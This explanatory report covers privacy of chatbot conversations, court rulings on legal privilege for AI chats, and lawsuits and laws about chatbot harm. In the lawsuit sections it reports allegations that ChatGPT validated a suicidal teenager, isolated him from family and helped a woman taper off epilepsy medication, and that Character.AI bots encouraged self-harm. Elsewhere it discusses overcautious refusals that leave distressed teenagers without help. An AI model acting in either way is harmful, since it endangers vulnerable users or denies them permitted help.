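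Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads but says it would explain its reasons if it had to reconsider. The head of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in Gemini, but Adweek had reported a month earlier that Google was telling advertisers to expect them in 2026.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis argues that warnings cannot solve the problem as long as the product encourages people to confide in it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for the most sensitive subjects, starting with health. In this mode, the company would not train on conversations, show ads or pick chats at random for staff to read. It would delete conversations quickly and log each time someone at the company opened one.

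Temporary chats already offer some of this, but nothing carries over between them, so a user has to list her medications again each time. In Sealed Mode, she could choose to keep a health profile with her conditions, medications and allergies. The company could not use the profile elsewhere, and she could read or delete it at any time. This would keep the main benefit of memory for health advice while limiting who else learns the information.

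With a policy alone, users would still have to trust the company. Christakis therefore wants technical barriers where possible, such as encryption and protected hardware that processes a conversation without showing it to staff. Apple has run such a system since 2024. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which the company cannot read a user's conversation with Meta AI, as Christakis reports in *Governments, Courts and the Battle Over Your Chatbot Conversations* (2026), the second part of his study.

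To keep people from using Sealed Mode to hide abuse, Christakis would limit it to health topics and have the chatbot turn away other requests. He would also keep narrow automatic checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, with human review in exceptional cases. His mode is therefore less strict than Meta's, and a user who takes the word "sealed" literally could misunderstand it. Because users cannot inspect the system themselves, it would also need an independent check. He leaves open whether that should be a technical standard or certification by a regulator.

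### Confidential chats and crisis alerts

A company must be able to read a conversation to judge whether its user is in danger. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, for instance, relies on staff to assess a flagged conversation before anyone receives a message. The table shows how tighter confidentiality would limit such features.

| Kind of chat | Who can read it | What the product can do in a crisis |
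|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Automatic systems and, for some chats, staff | Show a helpline, alert a relative after human review, or contact the police |
| Sealed Mode as Christakis proposes it | Automatic checks and, in rare cases, staff | Show a helpline; alert somebody after review in the gravest cases |
| Chat the company cannot read | Only software inside the protected hardware | Show a helpline; any alert to another person would go out without review |

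Without review, most alerts would be false alarms, as in the earlier made-up example. A helpline banner suits a confidential chat better, and the user could also choose to send part of the conversation to a reviewer. Neither option helps a girl who dismisses the banner and contacts nobody. Quick deletion would also limit safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

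Confidentiality may still lead more people to mention that they are in danger. Suppose 1,000 users are at serious risk. In an ordinary chat, 60% of them write about it, and the alert system detects 85.5% of those, the rate for strict review in the earlier example. In a confidential chat, 90% write about it, but nobody receives an alert.

| | Ordinary chat | Confidential chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns of the danger | 600 | 900 |
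| A relative receives an alert | 513 | 0 |

The confidential chat gives the model a chance to respond well to 300 more people, but 513 fewer families hear that something is wrong. It does more good only if an informed reply is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as an alert (513 ÷ 300). That might be true for an adult who has a doctor and tends to seek help, but for a 15-year-old who hides her problems, the alert may well be worth more. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much confidentiality increases disclosure.

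### What courts have ruled about chats on legal matters

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of evidence. In the US, one such privilege covers conversations between a client and a lawyer if the two keep them confidential and the purpose is legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts considered whether either rule covers conversations with a chatbot.

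In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors accused a financial executive, Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers had not told him to do. FBI agents later seized his devices, and his lawyers argued that about 31 documents recording these exchanges were privileged.

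Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected the claim. The judge gave three reasons why the lawyer–client privilege did not apply:

- **No lawyer took part.** Claude is not a lawyer, and recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.
- **The chats were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on prompts and answers and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
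- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice in the required sense.** He consulted Claude on his own initiative, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice. Rakoff considered this the closest of the three questions.

Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but sharing an existing document with a lawyer does not make it privileged. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, and these documents neither came from the lawyers nor reflected their strategy at the time. He added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as their agent.

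The point about training is weaker than it looks, because Rakoff cited a privacy policy from February 2025, when, according to Christakis, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users sent feedback. Dunning, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) note in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that the court also did not consider whether Heppner had opted out of training. A confidential mode might therefore change the answer on that point, but it would not make Claude a lawyer, and it would not have removed the copies from Heppner's devices. TechSpot reports that he was convicted of securities fraud and other charges in May.

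On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Michigan magistrate judge Anthony Patti ruled the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft documents. The employer wanted her prompts and its replies. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes her response that the other side "cannot discover what I think; that's my thought process".

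Patti agreed that the material was work product because it reflected the ChatGPT user's own preparation for the case. He ruled that she had not lost the protection by using ChatGPT, because people lose it only when they reveal material to an opponent or make it likely to reach one. He called AI programs "tools, not persons". He also refused the request because it came after the deadline, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*.

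The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Patti did not find that ChatGPT was Warner's lawyer. Warner was doing the work a lawyer would otherwise have done, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for his reports. But the judges do disagree, because Rakoff treated typing something into a chatbot as telling a third party, while Patti treated it as using a tool.

In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, Roth and Wexler describe two later decisions. In *Morgan v. V2X* (March 2026), a Colorado court also treated a self-represented litigant's chats as work product. That part of the ruling may carry little weight, because the other side had asked only for the name of the AI program. In *United States v. Kim* (June 2026), a New York judge rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for ChatGPT conversations. Privilege can still limit what investigators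 may search once they have the material.

All these cases concern people preparing for legal proceedings. The rules the courts applied would not protect a conversation about a marriage or antidepressants just because it was intimate.

### Other routes to a conversation

Courts can also order companies to hand over chats from people who have nothing to do with a case. In December 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright dispute. The second part of Christakis's study reports that the demand grew to more than 100 million within three months. The conversations were de-identified, but as with human review, the details people share can still identify them.

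A spouse or employer has a harder time getting somebody's chats from the company. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford's law school, argues that both prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what service providers may disclose. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*, the act probably prevents parties to a civil case from subpoenaing OpenAI for these chats. They can still ask the user for them.

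Government demands to OpenAI for user data are rare but increasing. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly one in ten million. This average is a poor guide to the risk for someone already under investigation or in a custody dispute. Chats also often reach criminal cases because people let the police look through their phones, and OpenAI's figures don't include those cases.

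Deleting a chat may not keep it from the authorities if they have already asked the company to preserve it. A newer possibility is a "reverse-prompt warrant", which would require the company to identify anyone who typed a particular question. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the government should need a warrant for chat logs, and that weak protection would discourage people from asking how to get abortion pills or leave an abusive partner. The claim about discouragement is plausible, but EFF presents it as an argument, not an experimental result.

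### Arguments over a privilege for AI conversations

Altman has proposed an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule, since courts have ordered it to hand over millions of conversations, but there are also arguments for some protection that don't depend on OpenAI's interests.

The strongest argument is about people who cannot get adequate legal help. Roth and Wexler imagine a poor defendant who has to evaluate a plea offer, choose a jury and question witnesses alone. If he plans this with a chatbot, prosecutors might read his strategy before the trial, which they normally could not do if a lawyer had typed the same prompts.

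Roth and Wexler do not think this requires a new privilege. Lawyer–client privilege can already cover a conversation with a non-lawyer, such as an interpreter or accountant, if it is necessary for getting legal help, even when the client chooses the helper. They would apply the same test to a chatbot that a client uses to organise facts for a meeting with her lawyer. Asking the chatbot for a second opinion would not always qualify. They also point out that the federal rules on work product explicitly cover documents that the parties themselves write, which Rakoff largely overlooks. They accept that Heppner might have lost under their approach too.

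On confidentiality, they argue that a client only has to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation secret, and that the law does not expect her to study an online service's technical fine print. That standard fits the interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, in which most people never read the privacy policy. If courts instead treat the policy as fair warning, many users will lose protection because of terms they never saw.

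The main argument against a broad privilege is that courts would lose evidence. Roth and Wexler mention a murder suspect in Florida who allegedly asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and they agree that such prompts should stay available. Existing privileges have an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, and a new privilege could include the same exception. Another objection is that people might run ordinary documents through a chatbot to hide them from a court. Critics can also point out that chatbots are not licensed, whereas the lawyers and doctors covered by existing privileges can lose their licences for breaching confidentiality.

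Another dispute is whether a privilege would make chatbot users more candid. One justification for any privilege is that people would not speak openly without it, so courts lose little evidence by granting it. Chatbot users already disclose a great deal without a privilege, which suggests that a new one would deprive courts of evidence without making users much more open. But some users disclose because they wrongly believe that the law protects them, and others hold back. If news of cases like Heppner's makes more people cautious, the argument for a privilege will become stronger. Researchers could test whether legal exposure affects candour by telling some participants that a court could read their chats and others that it could not.

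Even a broad privilege would leave most of the privacy problems in place, because it would not prevent leaks or stop a company from training on chats or using them to choose ads. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege Code May Matter More Than Courts* therefore argues for relying more on systems that the provider cannot read, since a company generally cannot hand over what it cannot access. But these systems do not protect the copy on the user's own phone, which only a legal rule could keep out of court.

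## Lawsuits, case reports and the laws that followed

Saved conversations can be used against the company as well as the user. When someone comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, the family's lawyers can compare the transcript with the product's design. The resulting lawsuits describe in unusual detail how advice can go wrong over time, but each side selects the details that help it. Moen (2026) reviewed court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

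### The Raine family and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later wrote to it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. In a later version of the suit, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they blame several design choices for his death.

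They allege that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, collected his values and beliefs and used them to make the chatbot seem like a confidant. They also allege that the product ignored accumulated signs of suicidal intent because OpenAI's rules required the model to assume good intentions. If both allegations are true, memory made the replies more personal without making them safer. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which are meant to carry such warning signs forward.

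The allegation about long sessions has the most support outside the family's account. According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. The complaint also cites OpenAI test results in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled 100% of single messages about self-harm instructions correctly, but only 73.5% of conversations with several turns. These results show a general weakness in the model, but they cannot establish what caused a particular reply to Adam.

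The parents also allege that the chatbot validated whatever he expressed and drew him away from his family. In one reply they quote, it told him his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In another, it discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might notice.

Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the suit, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. ChatGPT had no parental alerts at the time, and OpenAI announced them after the parents sued.

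The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. Until May 2024, the model was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm, and the new rules told it not to change the subject or quit the conversation. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that the family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. But the passage their lawyers quote also told the model to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. A refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, so on its own, the change is weak evidence of bad intent.

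OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also says that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people had ignored his cries for help. It attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, because its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

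OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. Both sides' counts can be accurate, since a chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. If it did, the case would show the limits of an escalation path that depends on the user acting, because someone who has ignored a suggestion many times may well ignore it again.

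In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Not all 12 are wrongful-death suits, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes them that way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion to combine them, which discusses eight cases, five of them involving a death. Three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so even perfect age prediction would not have given them the protections meant for teenagers.

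### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders in October 2024, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product in the legal sense. Google added that it had only invested in the app's maker and provided services to it.

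In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it, and pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools. By this reasoning, a company might be liable for a missing age check even if the law protected everything its chatbot wrote.

As Moen explains, the judge wrote that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. That ruling was narrower than the rejection of the free-speech argument that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. The parties then settled, and the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October 2026, so the court never decided whether the output was speech or whether the app had caused the death. The settlement terms are not on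 the docket.

Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits. A coalition of state attorneys general then told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company or its user data must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a sale could give another company the private conversations teenagers had with characters.

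Kentucky's attorney general is also suing Character.AI, alleging that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce this behaviour for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* and could not, but the company had already added safety measures, so the failed attempt provides little evidence about the earlier version.

### A medication case and a death without a warning

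A suit from October 2026 closely resembles the example of the girl and her antidepressants. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan's parents blame ChatGPT for helping her come off her epilepsy medication before she died. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for lowering the dose and was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

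No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has said of mental health cases generally, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that first filings often leave out important circumstances. In this case, it would matter what she told the chatbot about her epilepsy, whether it urged her to ask her doctor, and whether something else could explain her death.

If the parents are right, a system that looks for suicidal language might have found nothing to flag. Reducing the dose gradually can sound careful but still be dangerous for someone who needs the drug to prevent seizures. In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If his account is accurate, this would be a real case of under-triage.

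Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. Separate rules for minors would not have applied to her, and a referral to therapy would have sent her to the therapist she was already seeing. A feature like Trusted Contact could have alerted one of these people if she had set it up. But she might have stopped writing about her thoughts if she had known about the alerts, and we cannot tell from her case which was more likely.

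### What individual cases can prove

An authentic transcript proves that a product can fail in a particular way. It can also show the order of events over months, which an experiment with one 20-minute conversation cannot. If the Raine transcripts match the complaint, they show that warnings, referrals and harmful replies can occur in the same long exchange. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, although a settlement may keep them from the public.

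Cases cannot show how common such failures are, because the ones that become public are far from representative. A family may sue after a death if it finds the chats and a lawyer takes the case, but someone who called a friend at a chatbot's urging has no reason to sue.

They also rarely show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Suppose they died by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the worldwide average, and that ChatGPT had no effect on the rate:

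**900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year**

Some of these people would have discussed their thoughts with the chatbot, so tragic transcripts would exist whether it prevented thousands of deaths, caused thousands, or never made anyone's situation worse. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without a feature, for example while a company introduces it gradually.

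### How many people write to chatbots about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Headlines such as *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent* turned this into a count, based on the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time:

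**800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week**

The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI announced in September 2026 would be 1.8 million, but the share may have changed.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimate. For example, if its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, or 1 in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system also misses people who hint at their thoughts or never mention them.

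The estimate counts conversations, whether ChatGPT helped the person, hurt them or made no difference. It can't be combined with OpenAI's test results to estimate harm. GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had picked test cases that were likely to make the model fail, so the result doesn't mean that it failed 9% of the 1.2 million people. The experts who rated answers in this project also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

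Suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers whether or not they use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide. This figure covers a much longer period than a week and relies on self-reports, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are at lower risk.

A survey of 3,466 US adolescents comes closer to measuring harm. The research review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These rates are alarming, but they depend on what each teenager counted as encouragement and do not show how many acted on it. Some of the answers may also be about companion apps with much weaker safeguards than ChatGPT's.

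McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that published estimates differ because they measure different things. For example, one estimate is the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania (0.01%), and another is the share of teenagers who have used a chatbot as a companion (72%).

### What the new laws require

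California passed its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law uses a similar definition that includes remembering earlier conversations. Persistent memory can therefore help bring a general assistant under these laws, though a company may dispute that its product is a companion.

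The table compares the two laws, as passed, with the closest European rules.

| Law | Age | Crisis protocol | Reminders | Reporting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Extra duties towards users the company knows are minors | Prevent content that encourages self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the protocol | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is an AI | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | January 2026 |
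| New York, companion law | No separate rules for minors | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours: this is not a human | No regular crisis report | November 2025 |
| EU, AI Act | Bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm | None specific to chatbots | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No count of crisis conversations | Ban: February 2025; notice: August 2026 |
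| UK, Online Safety Act | Services it covers must protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, in some cases with strict age checks | None specific to chatbots | None specific to chatbots | No count of crisis conversations | Children's duties: July 2025 |

The UK act was written for search engines and services on which users share content, so a chatbot that neither works as a search engine nor lets users share content could fall outside it. In February 2026 the British government announced plans to close this gap.

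There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these rules reduce harm. California's first reports are not due until July 2027, and they will count how often companies referred users to a crisis service. That count would be high for a company that showed a helpline to everyone who mentioned sadness and low for one that missed most crises. It would not measure how many people got help. The reports would be more useful if they also estimated missed cases and false alarms.

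The reminders may do little for people seeking personal advice. The girl could ask about her tablets and leave within five minutes, long before the first reminder appeared at three hours. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night would see several, but Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-generated did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgement. A suggestion to take a break might work better than a label, though their experiment did not test one.

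SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Its rules for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, which could discourage companies from checking users' ages. A company that runs age prediction may learn of more minors and so take on more duties than a competitor that never checks.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for harm to minors, enforce age limits and use personal information. The inquiry does not itself require any design change, but the commission could use what it learns in later enforcement.

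State attorneys general are using older laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, including to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and a federal judge has since sent it back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

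A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and proving that is the hardest part of the families' cases. Such a suit could push companies to test their safety features before advertising them. It could also lead them to promise less without making the product safer.

### Objections to mandates

Requiring alerts by law would cause the same problems as voluntary alerts, false alarms and a loss of privacy, at every company the law covered. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted by eWeek, warns that human moderation raises privacy concerns. The objection is weaker against California's and New York's laws, which require companies to refer users to help but not to contact a relative. But people who see a helpline message after every sad remark could learn to ignore it.

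Mandatory identity checks would make many more adults show their face or an ID to ask an ordinary health question. People without documents could lose access, and every check creates another record that might leak. SB 243 avoids most of these problems because it does not require companies to verify every user's age. But a 15-year-old whom the company takes for an adult does not get the law's protections for minors.

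Restrictions could also take help away from young people who have no other source of it. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of them received no mental health care. This means about 7% of the age group had an episode and went without care. If a law made companies so cautious that their chatbots refused to discuss depression, some of these teenagers would lose the only source of advice they were willing to use.

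OpenAI makes a broader case against bans in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). It compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in young users, and help with learning is not evidence that the chatbot helps somebody in distress. Its argument also applies much less to crisis referrals or reminders, which leave the chatbot available.

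How much the loss of help matters depends on how good the help is. A teenager who would otherwise talk to nobody may benefit from a chatbot that listens and suggests a school nurse, but may be worse off with one that agrees with her plan to secretly lower her dose. A narrow law could require companies to keep answering health questions from minors, test how often their products give dangerous advice, and publish the results along with the rate of needless refusals.
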